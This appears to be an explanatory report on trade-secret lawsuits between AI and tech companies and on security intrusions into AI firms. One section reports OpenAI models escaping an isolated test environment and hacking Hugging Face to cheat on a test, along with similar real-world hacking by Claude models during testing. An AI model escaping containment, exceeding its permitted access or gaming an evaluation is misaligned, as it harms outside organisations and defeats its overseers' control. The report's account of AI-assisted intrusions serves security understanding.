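Two xAI employees had taken files at around the same time, while both were in touch with the same recruiter on an encrypted app. Judge Lin ruled that this was not enough to infer that OpenAI had encouraged the alleged thefts. Tishler (2026), a trade-secret lawyer, notes in *XAI V. OpenAI*, an analysis of the ruling, that xAI did not allege that OpenAI had made either man's job depend on handing over secrets.

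The timing is weak evidence that the recruiter encouraged the copying. People who plan to keep an employer's files generally copy them shortly before they leave, which is also when they talk to recruiters, so the two would probably coincide even if the recruiter had asked for nothing.

A company can also be liable if it acquires a secret itself, or if its employees use one in their work. But xAI did not allege that OpenAI had received any of the files or built them into its systems. Li never became an OpenAI employee, so he could not have used them in work there. Fraiture did start work at OpenAI, on 2 September 2025, but according to OpenAI's *Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike* (2025), xAI had itself alleged that he deleted the code from his personal device while he still worked at xAI. He could still have kept another copy or remembered the methods in the code, but xAI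 needed facts suggesting that he had.

The remaining argument was that OpenAI must have benefited, since people who had taken secrets were going to do similar work for a direct competitor. Some US states accept a version of this argument, known as inevitable disclosure, which lets a former employer sue on the ground that a person's new job will inevitably lead them to use what they know. California rejects it, a position Tishler traces to a 2002 decision, *Whyte v. Schlage Lock*. In that case, a state appeals court reasoned that the doctrine would turn an ordinary employment contract into a ban on working for competitors, which California generally does not allow. Lin likewise held that merely possessing a trade secret is not misappropriation.

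She wrote, "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself." She added that xAI might have valid claims against "a couple of its former employees", but OpenAI was the only defendant in this suit.

xAI's success against Li had made the suit against OpenAI harder to win. By keeping him out of OpenAI, Tishler observes, the restraining order removed any basis for arguing that the company had used his files through his work there. This does not mean that xAI made a mistake. If Li had the code, stopping him from using it was worth more than a better claim for damages afterwards.

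### The second attempt and the final dismissal

xAI asked Lin for a six-month pause to look for more evidence. She refused on 9 March 2026, saying that the company should have investigated properly before it sued, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026).

The new complaint, filed that month, focused on a presentation that Li allegedly gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI had released Grok 4 in July 2025. It claimed that OpenAI knew its next version of ChatGPT could not compete with Grok 4 at complex reasoning. xAI also said that OpenAI was behind in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers, and in other techniques for improving a model after its initial training. Li understood these methods, so xAI argued that OpenAI had wanted him to reveal them.

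This theory was better than the first because it concerned OpenAI's own conduct and offered a motive. But Lin ruled that the invitation to present did not show that OpenAI had pushed Li to reveal anything confidential, since interviewers routinely ask candidates about their previous work. xAI also had not shown that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have revealed confidential information.

The second gap matters because OpenAI could have acquired a secret without asking for one. If Li revealed a confidential method in an interview, his interviewers would have learned it, but OpenAI would be liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, that he was breaking a duty of secrecy. Engineers at different companies often work on the same problems, so an interviewer cannot always tell a secret from a technique that several companies use.

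On 15 June Lin dismissed the suit again, this time with prejudice. She considered any further amendment "futile", according to *OpenAI beats xAI trade secret suit as US judge calls amending* (Swift, 2026).

It is not clear whether xAI has appealed. The losing side in a federal civil case usually has 30 days after the final judgment to do so. In July 2026, Law360's case-tracking page, *X.AI Corp. et al v. OpenAI, Inc. et al* (2025), still listed the June dismissal as its latest coverage and did not mention an appeal. This is weak evidence that xAI did not appeal, because an appeal starts with a short notice that reporters may overlook.

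### What Lin left undecided

OpenAI won because xAI's allegations were insufficient even if true. Judge Lin did not have to examine OpenAI's code, hear from its engineers or compare its products with Grok to make either ruling. The rulings therefore did not establish whether OpenAI had any of xAI's secrets, or that anyone had stolen them.

No court has finally decided whether Li copied the source code, whether Fraiture copied files, or whether any of that material qualifies as a trade secret. A trial in Li's case could resolve some of these questions. The suit against OpenAI would not have settled Fraiture's personal liability, because he was not a defendant.

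In 2025 OpenAI denied that Li had given it an interview presentation on 13 July, the date in xAI's original complaint, and said the evidence would "unequivocally" show this. Judge Lin dismissed the later complaint without deciding whether Li gave a presentation, because she found the claim inadequate even if he had.

OpenAI also argued that xAI had sued in bad faith, to harass a competitor and frighten employees who might leave, and so might have to pay OpenAI's legal fees. Losing the case does not prove bad faith. According to Beck Reed Riden, the Ninth Circuit overturned a fee award in another trade-secret case in 2019, holding that even a meritless claim does not justify awarding fees without evidence of an improper motive.

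### Hiring from competitors and the evidence of use

Lin was concerned about how a ruling for xAI would affect other employers. A company cannot search a candidate's personal accounts, so it may have no way to know that a new employee has kept files from an old job. If the employee's having those files were enough to make the company liable, she reasoned, it would face a lawsuit whenever it hired such a person. Employers could also hardly interview experienced engineers if merely asking about past work made them liable.

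This would affect AI companies strongly because they hire so much from one another. OpenAI noted that xAI's own founders had come from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. It also said that it tells new staff not to bring confidential information with them and makes them agree in writing. Such a promise is easy to make and does not prove that nobody breaks it, but it gives an employer some evidence that it did not want the files.

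The ruling is less well suited to AI secrets that can be passed on in conversation, such as a training method that takes only a few sentences to explain. A job candidate may reveal one without being asked for a secret, by answering a question about how they improved a model's reasoning too fully in order to get the job. Under Lin's approach, the former employer must show that the interviewer pushed for confidential details or had reason to know that the answer contained them, and it will rarely have a recording of the interview to use as evidence.

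Tishler suggests what might have saved xAI's suit: a recruiter's instruction to bring confidential material, a job offer that depended on bringing it, or signs of xAI's methods in OpenAI's products. A company that wanted secrets could easily avoid giving such an instruction or making such an offer, and signs of a stolen method are hard to see from outside. A company whose customer list has been stolen may notice when a rival starts calling its customers. But when a chatbot becomes better at reasoning, its maker may have used a stolen method, developed the same method independently or trained the model for longer.

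A plaintiff normally looks for evidence of use in the defendant's records through discovery, but it reaches that stage only if its complaint survives. xAI therefore had to point to signs that OpenAI had used its secrets before it could inspect OpenAI's records, where the best evidence would be. Lin's comment that xAI should have investigated first is fair for xAI's own logs and former employees, but less helpful for OpenAI's internal systems, which xAI had no right to enter.

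Plaintiffs have sometimes overcome this difficulty. In a 2019 case, the self-driving-car company WeRide persuaded a judge that a competitor founded by its former chief executive was probably using its code. An expert had testified that nobody could have developed the competitor's driving features independently in the ten weeks since a former WeRide employee had left. The position of the radar on the roof of the competitor's car also matched WeRide's design. Comparable evidence would be harder to find against OpenAI, which had many researchers and had been improving its models for years.

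If OpenAI's engineers had copied xAI's source code, experts could use discovery to look for matching passages in OpenAI's code and check when they first appeared there. Beck Reed Riden argues that there is a more basic problem, because even the people who build AI models do not fully understand how they work. That is true of finished models, but it overstates the difficulty, since experts could trace copied code without understanding how the resulting model works. An idea that someone had described in an interview and OpenAI's engineers had rewritten in their own way would be much harder to trace.

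xAI did not have to rely entirely on what it could observe from outside. It had examined some of Li's devices before it sued him, and a few weeks before it sued OpenAI, Lin allowed it to seek evidence from him on a fast schedule. If he had sent the code to OpenAI, his messages and accounts might have shown it. The FBI's seizure of his electronics and his Fifth Amendment objections may have limited what xAI could learn. But xAI can still gather evidence in its suit against Li, and federal courts let the parties to a case demand relevant documents from outsiders, including a company that has already won its own dismissal. Such evidence would help xAI against Li, but xAI could use it against OpenAI only after getting the June judgment overturned or reopened.

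## What do other lawsuits over departing engineers show?

In other civil suits over staff who left for rivals, the plaintiffs have often had good evidence that someone copied files, but much less evidence that the new employer used them. In five such suits, filed between 2023 and 2026, the new employers were Nvidia, OpenAI and three start-ups. Two ended in settlements, and none is known to have reached a trial. The only known criminal conviction connected with these suits came from a German court.

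### Valeo's code on a shared screen

In 2020 Mercedes-Benz hired the chip company Nvidia to work on automated driving, and the car-parts maker Valeo supplied ultrasonic sensors for the project. Mohammad Moniruzzaman worked on it as a Valeo engineer until August 2021, then joined Nvidia the next month and continued the same work. In *Valeo Schalter und Sensoren GmbH v. NVIDIA Corporation* (2025), the US District Court for the Northern District of California wrote that neither company disputed that he had downloaded Valeo's source code and documents to his personal computer, or that he had access to them while he wrote software at Nvidia.

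Valeo did not notice that Moniruzzaman had taken its code until about six months after he changed jobs, according to its complaint, quoted in Silicon Republic's *Nvidia sued for ‘stealing’ trade secrets from German arm of Valeo*. Then, on a video call between the Valeo and Nvidia teams, he minimised a slide presentation and his former colleagues saw a file of Valeo's code on his screen. The file path still read "ValeoDocs", Fortune (2023) reported. His former colleagues took a screenshot, and an audit of Valeo's systems showed how much he had taken. In May 2022 German police searched his home and found Valeo documents and hardware pinned to the walls of his workspace. His laptop held the source code.

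Nvidia put the engineer on leave at once and later dismissed him. It argued that he had acted alone, that any use of Valeo's secrets had happened without its knowledge, and that it had since removed everything he had added to its code. Valeo replied that the removal was incomplete, partly because Nvidia's engineers could still open old versions of the code.

A Stuttgart court convicted the engineer, Moniruzzaman, in September 2023 and ordered him to pay €14,400, BNN Bloomberg reported. But Valeo's two German suits against Nvidia failed. In the first, the court found that Valeo had not shown that Nvidia possessed any of its secrets. In the second, Valeo withdrew its allegations after receiving the findings of a neutral, court-appointed expert.

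Valeo sued again in California in November 2023 and did better there. In August 2025 the judge sent most of the case to a jury on circumstantial evidence. Nvidia had not used a "clean room", in which engineers who have never seen the disputed code write the replacement, its parking software had improved quickly after failures in March 2023, and some of its functions resembled Valeo's. The judge also relied on earlier rulings that a company can "use" a secret by treating it as a starting point or by learning from it which mistakes to avoid, so an owner does not have to find its own lines of code in a rival's product.

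The judge ruled for Nvidia on one secret because Valeo relied on its expert's reading of emails without giving the court the emails themselves. The judge also rejected an argument that a second former Valeo engineer must have revealed a secret because of the work he later did at Nvidia. That argument was close to the doctrine of inevitable disclosure, which California courts reject.

The German and Californian rulings are compatible because the first German court found that Valeo had not proved its case, while the Californian judge decided only that a reasonable jury could accept it. The companies settled in December 2025, a month before the trial, and did not disclose the terms, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Settles Trade Secrets Case Over Engineer Who Stole Data* (2025).

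### Apple's suit against OpenAI

Apple sued OpenAI in July 2026 over designs for consumer devices, not AI models. Apple's *Complaint for Trade Secret Misappropriation and Breach of Contract* (2026) also names io Products, a device start-up that OpenAI bought in 2025, and two former Apple employees. Its accusations about OpenAI's own conduct are more specific than xAI's were.

One of them, the electrical engineer Chang Liu, left for OpenAI in January 2026. Apple says he kept a work laptop, found that a software bug still let him into Apple's shared folders, and spent several weeks downloading dozens of files about its hardware, including unreleased products. The other, Tang Tan, spent 24 years at Apple and is now OpenAI's chief hardware officer. He allegedly told candidates who still worked at Apple to bring "Actual parts" to their interviews for "show and tell". xAI had also accused OpenAI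 of encouraging employees to steal confidential information, but Judge Lin found that xAI had not pointed to any misconduct by OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026).

Much of Apple's evidence comes from messages left on the work laptop of a colleague Liu was recruiting. In one, according to Apple, Liu wrote "LOL" about his continued access. OpenAI and both men deny the allegations. They say the suit depends on Apple's unauthorised monitoring of Liu's personal messages after he left, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets* (2026).

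OpenAI published some of Liu's other messages in *Apple is getting this wrong* (2026). In them, former colleagues at Apple ask him where to find files and how certain designs work, as late as March 2026. One Apple employee called the exchange "highly irregular" and asked to leave the thread. The messages support OpenAI's claim that Apple staff sought Liu's help. They do not explain why he would have downloaded files for weeks or told his colleague how to copy files without alerting the security team, as Apple alleges.

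The companies also disagree about a warning in February. Apple said it had written to OpenAI and received no answer, while OpenAI said Apple's lawyers had emailed the wrong person. The emails OpenAI published suggest that neither account is complete. OpenAI's general counsel did receive an email from Apple's lawyer about former employees keeping confidential information. A few minutes later he received another, meant for someone else, thanking him for a phone call he had never made. He asked Apple whether the lawyer represented it, and Apple said yes. OpenAI says it heard nothing more until the suit.

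In October Judge Edward Davila said he was "highly likely" to grant Apple an injunction (AppleInsider, *OpenAI swears it won't use the Apple trade secrets*, 2026), which suggests that he found Apple's early evidence persuasive. OpenAI then agreed not to use the disputed information and to have the devices of 14 employees copied for examination (Levytam, *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets*, 2026). The agreement was not an admission, since OpenAI would lose little by promising not to use stolen secrets if it had none.

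Davila also ordered OpenAI to hand over some records early and allowed Apple to question three people under oath. The order did not decide whether Apple's allegations were true, as Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit* (2026) notes. The trial is due to start on 19 July 2027, according to Inquisitr's *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it* (2026).

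On 27 November OpenAI countersued over the former employee it accuses of taking device files back to Apple. It said he had stayed only six months and that stealing the documents "may have been his reason for joining OpenAI". OpenAI bases this suspicion on the timing. Apple denies using him to obtain OpenAI's information.

### Palantir's former staff at Percepta

Palantir, which sells data-analysis and AI software, sued two former employees, Radha Jain and Joanna Cohen, in October 2025. It accused them of taking documents to help launch a "copycat" company, Percepta, and said it had trusted them with its "crown jewels", including source code, according to Bloomberg Law's *Palantir Says Top AI Engineers Stole Secrets for ‘Copycat’* (2025). Palantir later added Percepta's chief executive, Hirsh Jain, who is not related to Radha Jain, as a defendant.

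In *Palantir Technologies, Inc. v. Radha Jain, et al.*, the evidence of copying that persuaded Judge Paul Oetken was narrower than the complaint. He found that on the day Cohen resigned, she sent herself several documents over Slack, downloaded them to her phone and deleted them from her laptop. In the three days around her resignation, she also opened 62 documents in a library of sales material, more than in the previous four months combined, and photographed some of what was on her screen. The copied material he described was mostly about sales, planning and customers.

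Cohen's Slack messages had set off an alert in February 2025, but Palantir did not sue until eight months later, in the month Percepta publicly launched. The defendants argued that this delay undermined Palantir's claim that it urgently needed the court's help. Oetken disagreed, because Palantir had known only vaguely what Percepta was doing.

Cohen said she had sent herself the documents for work and that having them on her phone helped when she travelled, but she could not explain why she had needed those particular ones. The defendants also said she had since returned everything and that not all of it was confidential. Oetken accepted there was no evidence that Percepta or its investor, General Catalyst, had any Palantir material.

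In February 2026 the judge issued a preliminary injunction, an order that lasts until the case is decided. It bars Cohen from using or disclosing Palantir's confidential information and temporarily bars both Jains from recruiting Palantir's staff. The judge refused to stop any of the three from working at Percepta. Palantir had based its request on their employment contracts, so he did not need to decide whether any document was a trade secret.

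### Tesla's robot hands and Scale AI's customer files

Tesla sued Zhongjie "Jay" Li and his start-up, Proception, in June 2025. Li had worked on hand sensors for Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus. Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla accused him of downloading Optimus files to two personal phones in the weeks before he left. Tesla also said the robotic hands that Proception later showed in public were strikingly similar to Tesla's own, according to heise online's *Humanoid robot hands*.

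An owner can notice a resemblance like this more easily than a stolen training method. But it is weaker evidence of theft than it seems, because two teams that copy the human hand will make some of the same choices.

In November 2025, a judge refused Tesla's request to stop Proception from shipping any products. Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Denied Injunction in Robotics Startup Trade Secrets Suit* (2025) reports that Tesla had identified its alleged secrets well enough and shown that it would probably suffer lasting harm without an order, but had not shown that it was likely to prove misappropriation. By June 2026, the two sides had settled, and Proception had raised $11 million and begun shipping its robotic hand, according to The Next Web's *A former Tesla Optimus engineer settled a trade secret lawsuit* (2026).

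In September 2025, Scale AI, which supplies labelled data for training AI models, sued its competitor Mercor in a case involving Eugene Ling, a manager rather than an engineer. Scale accused Ling of moving more than 100 documents, including customer strategies, to a personal Google Drive while he was in contact with Mercor, according to Bloomberg Law's *Scale AI Sues Rival Startup Mercor, Alleging Secrets Theft* (2025). Scale also alleged that he shared the documents with Mercor, according to Axios' *Scale AI sues rival "unicorn" Mercor* (2025).

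Mercor confirmed that Ling had told it about old documents in his drive, but said it had never opened them. Six days earlier, Mercor had offered to have him destroy them, according to TechCrunch's *Scale AI is suing a former employee and rival Mercor*. The offer may have been made in good faith, but Scale had reason to hesitate, because deleting the files might also have deleted the evidence of who had opened them. There seem to be no reports of a ruling or settlement.

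### Why the courts establish so little

Judges make most of their rulings in these suits before anyone has tested all the evidence, and each type of ruling decides a limited question.

| Type of ruling | What the judge or jury decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Motion to dismiss | Whether the owner's allegations, if true, would support a claim | xAI lost against OpenAI |
| Preliminary injunction | Mainly whether the owner is likely to win, and to suffer harm that money cannot repair | Palantir partly won; Tesla lost |
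| Summary judgment | Whether a reasonable jury could find for the owner | Valeo mostly won |
| Trial | Whether the misappropriation more likely than not took place | None of these suits |

Tesla's defeat therefore does not clear Li, nor does Valeo's success show that Nvidia used Valeo's code. Oetken did make provisional findings about what Cohen copied, but later evidence could change them.

Both sides have good reasons to settle before trial. The owner of a trade secret usually needs most urgently to recover the files and stop anyone from using them, which an early court order or agreement can achieve. A trial may bring damages, but it costs more and risks exposing details of the secret. Investors and customers may avoid a start-up that is being sued while a court could still ban its product. Settlements tend to be confidential, so outsiders rarely learn whether the new employer paid anything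 or changed its product.

### Do companies sue to stop people from leaving?

OpenAI makes this accusation directly in its countersuit. It says Apple encourages employees to work on personal devices and accounts, prevents them from separating work files from private ones when they leave, and can then accuse almost anyone of theft. OpenAI calls this "a trap that can be sprung" when Apple wants to slow a competitor. Apple replies that its case concerns deliberate theft, not files that people kept by accident.

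Lawyers quoted in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* describe trade-secret suits as a powerful tool against competitors and former employees. They say companies use trade-secret law partly because other intellectual-property protections for AI technology are relatively weak. That weakness gives companies a legitimate reason to sue as well as a tactical one.

Palantir's case provides better evidence of deterrence than OpenAI's accusation, because a judge examined what Palantir asked for. Palantir's contracts with Radha Jain and Cohen barred them from doing their old kind of work at any "similar" company for a year. When Judge Oetken asked which jobs they could take at Percepta, Palantir could name only janitor and chief operating officer. He found that the clause would keep them out of almost any AI or data-analytics company, and that it was probably unenforceable.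 Palantir also asked him to bar Hirsh Jain, whose contract had no such clause, from working at Percepta.

Palantir lost on these points, but the suit still kept Radha Jain and Cohen away from their jobs for three and a half months, because they had agreed in November 2025 not to work for Percepta until Oetken ruled. Other Palantir employees who were thinking of leaving could see that they might be kept from a new job for as long, even if they defended a suit successfully.

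The main argument against the deterrence view is that several of the companies that sued had strong evidence of copying. Nvidia did not dispute that Moniruzzaman had taken Valeo's files, Cohen did not dispute that she had sent herself Palantir files, and Mercor acknowledged that Ling had Scale files. OpenAI's position is also awkward because it accuses its own former employee of sending files to personal accounts, while saying that Apple can use this kind of evidence as a trap.

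But an owner can have a sound claim about files and still use the suit to discourage departures. The orders it requests are a better guide to its aims than the strength of its evidence. Orders to return files and search devices protect the secret, while a ban on working for a competitor also keeps skilled people away from that competitor. Palantir asked for both. Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, made a similar distinction in Reuters' *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026). He said California allows OpenAI to hire hundreds of Apple's employees, but OpenAI would have a problem if they took confidential documents and it was using them.

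No one knows how many people such suits deter. OpenAI says 400 employees have left Apple to join it, but that total does not separate those who left before Apple sued from those who left afterwards, and nobody has counted the people who decided to stay.

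## How have outsiders broken into AI companies since 2024?

In 2026, security researchers got into internal systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic and told the companies what they had found. The researchers reached mainly business information at Anthropic, and they say they could have opened OpenAI's core source code but chose not to. That July, AI models that OpenAI was testing also broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. These three intrusions are the best documented since 2024, and nobody has publicly linked any of them to a criminal group or a foreign government.

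### Cathedral's entry into Anthropic

In October 2026, Cathedral, a young cybersecurity start-up, told Anthropic that Cathedral's AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. Cathedral's four founders are former staff members of the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office. The Washington Post reviewed a draft of Cathedral's report and published the story on 26 October.

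The agents got in through business software Anthropic had bought from other companies, as Abdullahi reported in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (2026). Many firms use such tools for administration, sales and personnel. Cathedral told the suppliers about the flaws but has not named them publicly, for security reasons.

Cathedral and Anthropic agree that the agents got in, but they describe the access differently. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that, according to Cathedral's draft, the agents reached meeting transcripts, salary and job-offer details, and Slack messages in which staff discussed Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had entered a limited part of its sales, HR and IT systems. These held some business contacts at customers and partners, and basic user account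 records, according to a Chinese summary of the Post's story, 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026). Anthropic said the researchers had not reached its source code, its model weights or customers' conversations with its models.

The Slack messages are the part most likely to have contained research secrets, but Anthropic's assurance, as the press reported it, did not cover them. Nobody has published the messages, so it is unclear whether staff were discussing something like a training method or only a launch date. It is also unclear whether the 2023 breach of OpenAI's internal forum exposed research secrets.

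Anthropic said that before those 12 hours, Cathedral had spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software. If so, the agents were fast only once they turned to the suppliers' tools. This is some evidence that Anthropic protected its own software better than the products it bought, although a more capable attacker might have broken into Anthropic's software too.

Anthropic said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, which implies that the monitoring missed the rest. The company said it cut off access the same day. It also informed federal officials and stopped using the affected software until the suppliers confirmed they had fixed it. It had no evidence that anyone else had exploited the flaws, according to Europa Press' *Agentes de IA de una 'startup' acceden a Anthropic* (2026).

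Cathedral was working under Anthropic's bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting security flaws, so it had permission for at least part of what it did. Anthropic says Cathedral did not fully follow the programme's rules or disclose everything it had done inside the systems. Cathedral replies that it followed best practice and kept its access to data to a minimum. An outsider cannot tell who is right without seeing the programme's terms and Anthropic's logs.

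### How serious was the Anthropic intrusion?

In its draft, Cathedral described a severe gap between new attack methods and the defences around America's most vulnerable technology. Anthropic said this description exaggerated the implications for national security.

A senior Trump administration official, speaking anonymously, took Cathedral's side. 凤凰网 reports that the official was shocked at how quickly the start-up had entered a company whose technology the official compared to nuclear-weapons material. The official worried that foreign competitors might not be far behind. The comparison with weapons is plausible because of Anthropic's models, but by the company's account the agents never reached them. A foreign intelligence service could still use personnel records and internal messages to choose which employees to bribe, deceive or recruit.

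Every party to this dispute has a stake in it. Cathedral sells cybersecurity tools, has raised $160 million, and had recently signed contracts with three federal agencies, so alarm about AI companies' security is good for its business. The administration had clashed with Anthropic earlier in the year, when the Pentagon barred the company from federal systems for refusing to let its technology be used for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Anthropic wants to reassure its customers.

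The most useful opinion therefore comes from Alex Stamos, chief information security officer of the AI coding company Cognition, who reviewed Cathedral's report at the Post's request. He said the researchers had found significant problems. He called the risk from connecting outside applications to a company's systems a huge problem for everyone, but thought Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

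A month earlier, in September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had helped train Anthropic's models, resigned publicly and accused the company of handling dangerous technology irresponsibly. One of his complaints was about the same weakness, its reliance on conventional commercial software.

### Hacktron's route to OpenAI's source code

Three researchers at another security start-up, Hacktron AI, got much closer to research secrets. They began on 23 July 2026 with OpenAI's public help forum, which is separate from the internal forum that a hacker entered in 2023. The public forum runs on software from another company, Discourse, and the researchers found a flaw in how it handled uploaded images. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic's Claude helped cybersecurity researchers breach OpenAI* (2026) reports that they then used a second flaw, in OpenAI's own sign-on system, to take over employees' accounts.

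One of these accounts let them use Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which the account's owner had connected to the company's private code. The researchers told the agent to propose a harmless change in the repository that holds the core source code for OpenAI's AI systems. This proved they had access without requiring them to read the code. They then stopped and updated their report to OpenAI.

*Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the Wall Street Journal's sources said the repository contained "OpenAI's algorithmic secrets". A thief with the same access might have copied years of work on how to train and run models. The evidence that Hacktron did not do so is its own word, which its conduct supports. The team reported the problem about three hours after taking control of the forum and wanted OpenAI to confirm the discovery.

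OpenAI fixed its part of the problem within 14 hours and paid the researchers $6,500. It appears to have learned of the intrusion from them, since no account mentions an alert from its own monitoring. Hacktron published its findings in mid-September, about seven weeks after telling OpenAI.

The intrusion more likely happened in July than in June, the date Deutscher gives. Slashdot's *Gemini Breached Three Outside Systems, and Claude-Using Researchers Breached OpenAI* (2026) quotes Hacktron's post, which dates it to 25 July. The researchers also relied on Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released on 24 July.

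An older Claude model had helped Hacktron's researchers attack their own copy of the forum, but the method failed against the real one. The newer model solved that problem within hours. Hacktron said in a post, quoted in CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT*, that it took "less than 72 hours" to get from the first discovery to the repository. The researchers were specialists who chose the target and guided the model, so an amateur with the same model might not have succeeded. Still, the team was small, and the same work might once have taken much longer.

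Hacktron's route depended on how OpenAI's staff use AI agents. When an employee connects an agent to the company's code, messages and email, the agent can work in all of them, and anyone who takes over the employee's account can use it to do the same. *用魔法打败魔法，OpenAI被Claude“黑了*, an article by 李 on a Chinese financial news site, recommends that companies guard such agents' credentials almost as strictly as those of system administrators.

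### OpenAI's models at Hugging Face

In May 2024, Hugging Face disclosed that it had detected unauthorised access to Spaces, its service for running AI applications. It suspected that someone had seen some of the passwords and access keys that customers stored there. This material belonged to the customers and was not Hugging Face's own research. The company announced the intrusion within days of detecting it and did not identify the intruder.

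In July 2026 Hugging Face reported a second attack, which it believed an AI system had carried out from start to finish. Five days later, on 21 July, OpenAI said that its own models were responsible. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had been testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol, then its most powerful public model, and of a stronger unreleased one. The models escaped from an environment meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into Hugging Face to cheat on the test.

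The OpenAI models entered Hugging Face through stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, according to The Record. Hugging Face found that they had gained administrator control over parts of its internal systems and could have changed its private source code. It saw no sign that they had altered any public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Hugging Face then closed the routes the models had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced its credentials.

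Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI realized that OpenAI was responsible. After OpenAI's own investigation found that its models held Hugging Face credentials, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke them and learned that it had already done so. This account comes from *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which is based on OpenAI's presentation at a security conference.

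The models used other companies' services along the way. One was the cloud platform Modal, where a customer had set up a test environment in which anyone on the internet could run code. Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, told Claims Journal that "Modal’s platform wasn’t compromised", although some reports described this as access to Modal's own systems. OpenAI writes in its technical report on the incident that the models also used credentials that other organisations had left publicly exposed.

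On 19 July, agents that OpenAI was testing gained administrator access to part of the company's own cloud infrastructure and reached credentials for several internal systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI says the agents were trying to complete their security tests. It is unclear whether the credentials would have given access to the systems that hold research secrets.

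No one is reported to have told the models to attack Hugging Face, so this was not an ordinary theft of trade secrets. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, praised OpenAI's cooperation afterwards. A company could still lose secrets this way, without a human thief, if a model under test copied another developer's code and the model's developer kept the copy.

In July, Anthropic disclosed three similar incidents in which Claude models hacked real organisations during its tests, though it has not said that the victims were AI companies. The Record reports that the models used an internet connection Anthropic had left open by mistake, and treated what they found as part of the exercise.

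### Attempts by state-linked groups

The clearest public example of a state-linked attempt on an AI company's staff dates from 2024. OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024) describes a suspected China-based group that sent OpenAI employees spear-phishing emails, which are written to trick particular people into opening a harmful file or revealing a password. The group was also targeting governments around the world at the time.

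In its full report that month, OpenAI said its security controls had kept the emails out of employees' work inboxes, so the attempt appears to have failed. The company also banned ChatGPT accounts, probably the group's, that had been used to research software flaws and write code. The attribution is tentative because OpenAI relied on an assessment from a source it called credible but did not name.

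Other similar-sounding cases involve misuse of a company's product. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic said that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its coding tool against about 30 organisations. The hackers used the tool as customers, which does not mean they had entered Anthropic's internal systems.

A failed phishing campaign is little evidence of how often state-linked groups succeed. Companies can count the emails they block, but they may miss a successful intrusion because the group would try to hide it.

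### Did the intruders reach research secrets?

In the known cases, intruders had access to more research material than they are known to have read or copied.

| Intrusion | What the intruders reached | Research material they saw or could have seen |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, May 2024 | Possibly customers' passwords and access keys | None reported |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Parts of its internal systems | Private source code, which the models could have changed |
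| OpenAI, July 2026 | Employees' accounts and the private code repository | Core source code, which the researchers say they did not read |
| Anthropic, October 2026 | Sales, HR and IT records, and Slack messages | Staff discussions of advanced models |

No company has reported that an intruder took model weights in any of these cases. Weights are easier to guard than code and discussions, which hundreds of engineers need every day and often reach through the same accounts they use for email and AI agents.

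The OpenAI case is the most worrying for research secrets, because no technical barrier seems to have stopped Hacktron from reading the code. Anthropic says its defences stopped Cathedral's direct attacks. It would be unfair to compare the two companies on this evidence, because different teams attacked them with different methods and Anthropic's account of the failed attacks is self-reported.

The public record probably overstates the share of intruders who mean no harm, because security researchers publish their break-ins to win customers and credit, while spies and criminals have reason to hide theirs. Cathedral and Hacktron show what kinds of access were possible, but not who else may have had it.

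In both cases, part of the weakness was in third-party software. At OpenAI, the flaw was in an image-handling component used by Discourse, the company's forum software. The component's developers had fixed the flaw about a year earlier, but Discourse had not adopted the fix, so the forum would have been vulnerable even if all of OpenAI's own code had been secure.

Bug-bounty programmes do not fully solve this problem, because a company can't freely invite strangers to attack another company's product. OpenAI's programme excluded the forum software, so OpenAI paid Hacktron only for the flaw in the sign-on system, but a hostile intruder would ignore that exclusion. AI companies could ask their suppliers to allow such tests, or keep the suppliers' products separate from accounts that can open research code.

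## How were the known thefts discovered, and what did company controls miss?

Automated alerts exposed two of the seven insider cases that are best documented publicly. In the others, the company learned from an outside tip, a routine log review, a file left open on a shared screen or a recorder behind a television, or has not clearly explained how it found out. At Google and xAI, the logs already contained evidence of the copying, but nobody had examined it.

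### How long the cases went unnoticed

| Person and company | First known taking | Discovery | Detection lag | What led to the discovery | Still employed at discovery? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moniruzzaman, Valeo | By August 2021 | About March 2022 | At least about six months | Chance: former colleagues saw a file on a shared screen | No |
| Ding, Google | 21 May 2022 | About 29 December 2023 | 587 days | Outside tip, then a search of logs | Yes, but he had resigned three days earlier |
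| Engineer in the Iran case, Google | Not public | August 2023 | Unknown | Automated detection | Apparently yes |
| Cohen, Palantir | The day she resigned, early 2025 | February 2025 | Probably days | Automated alert | She had resigned |
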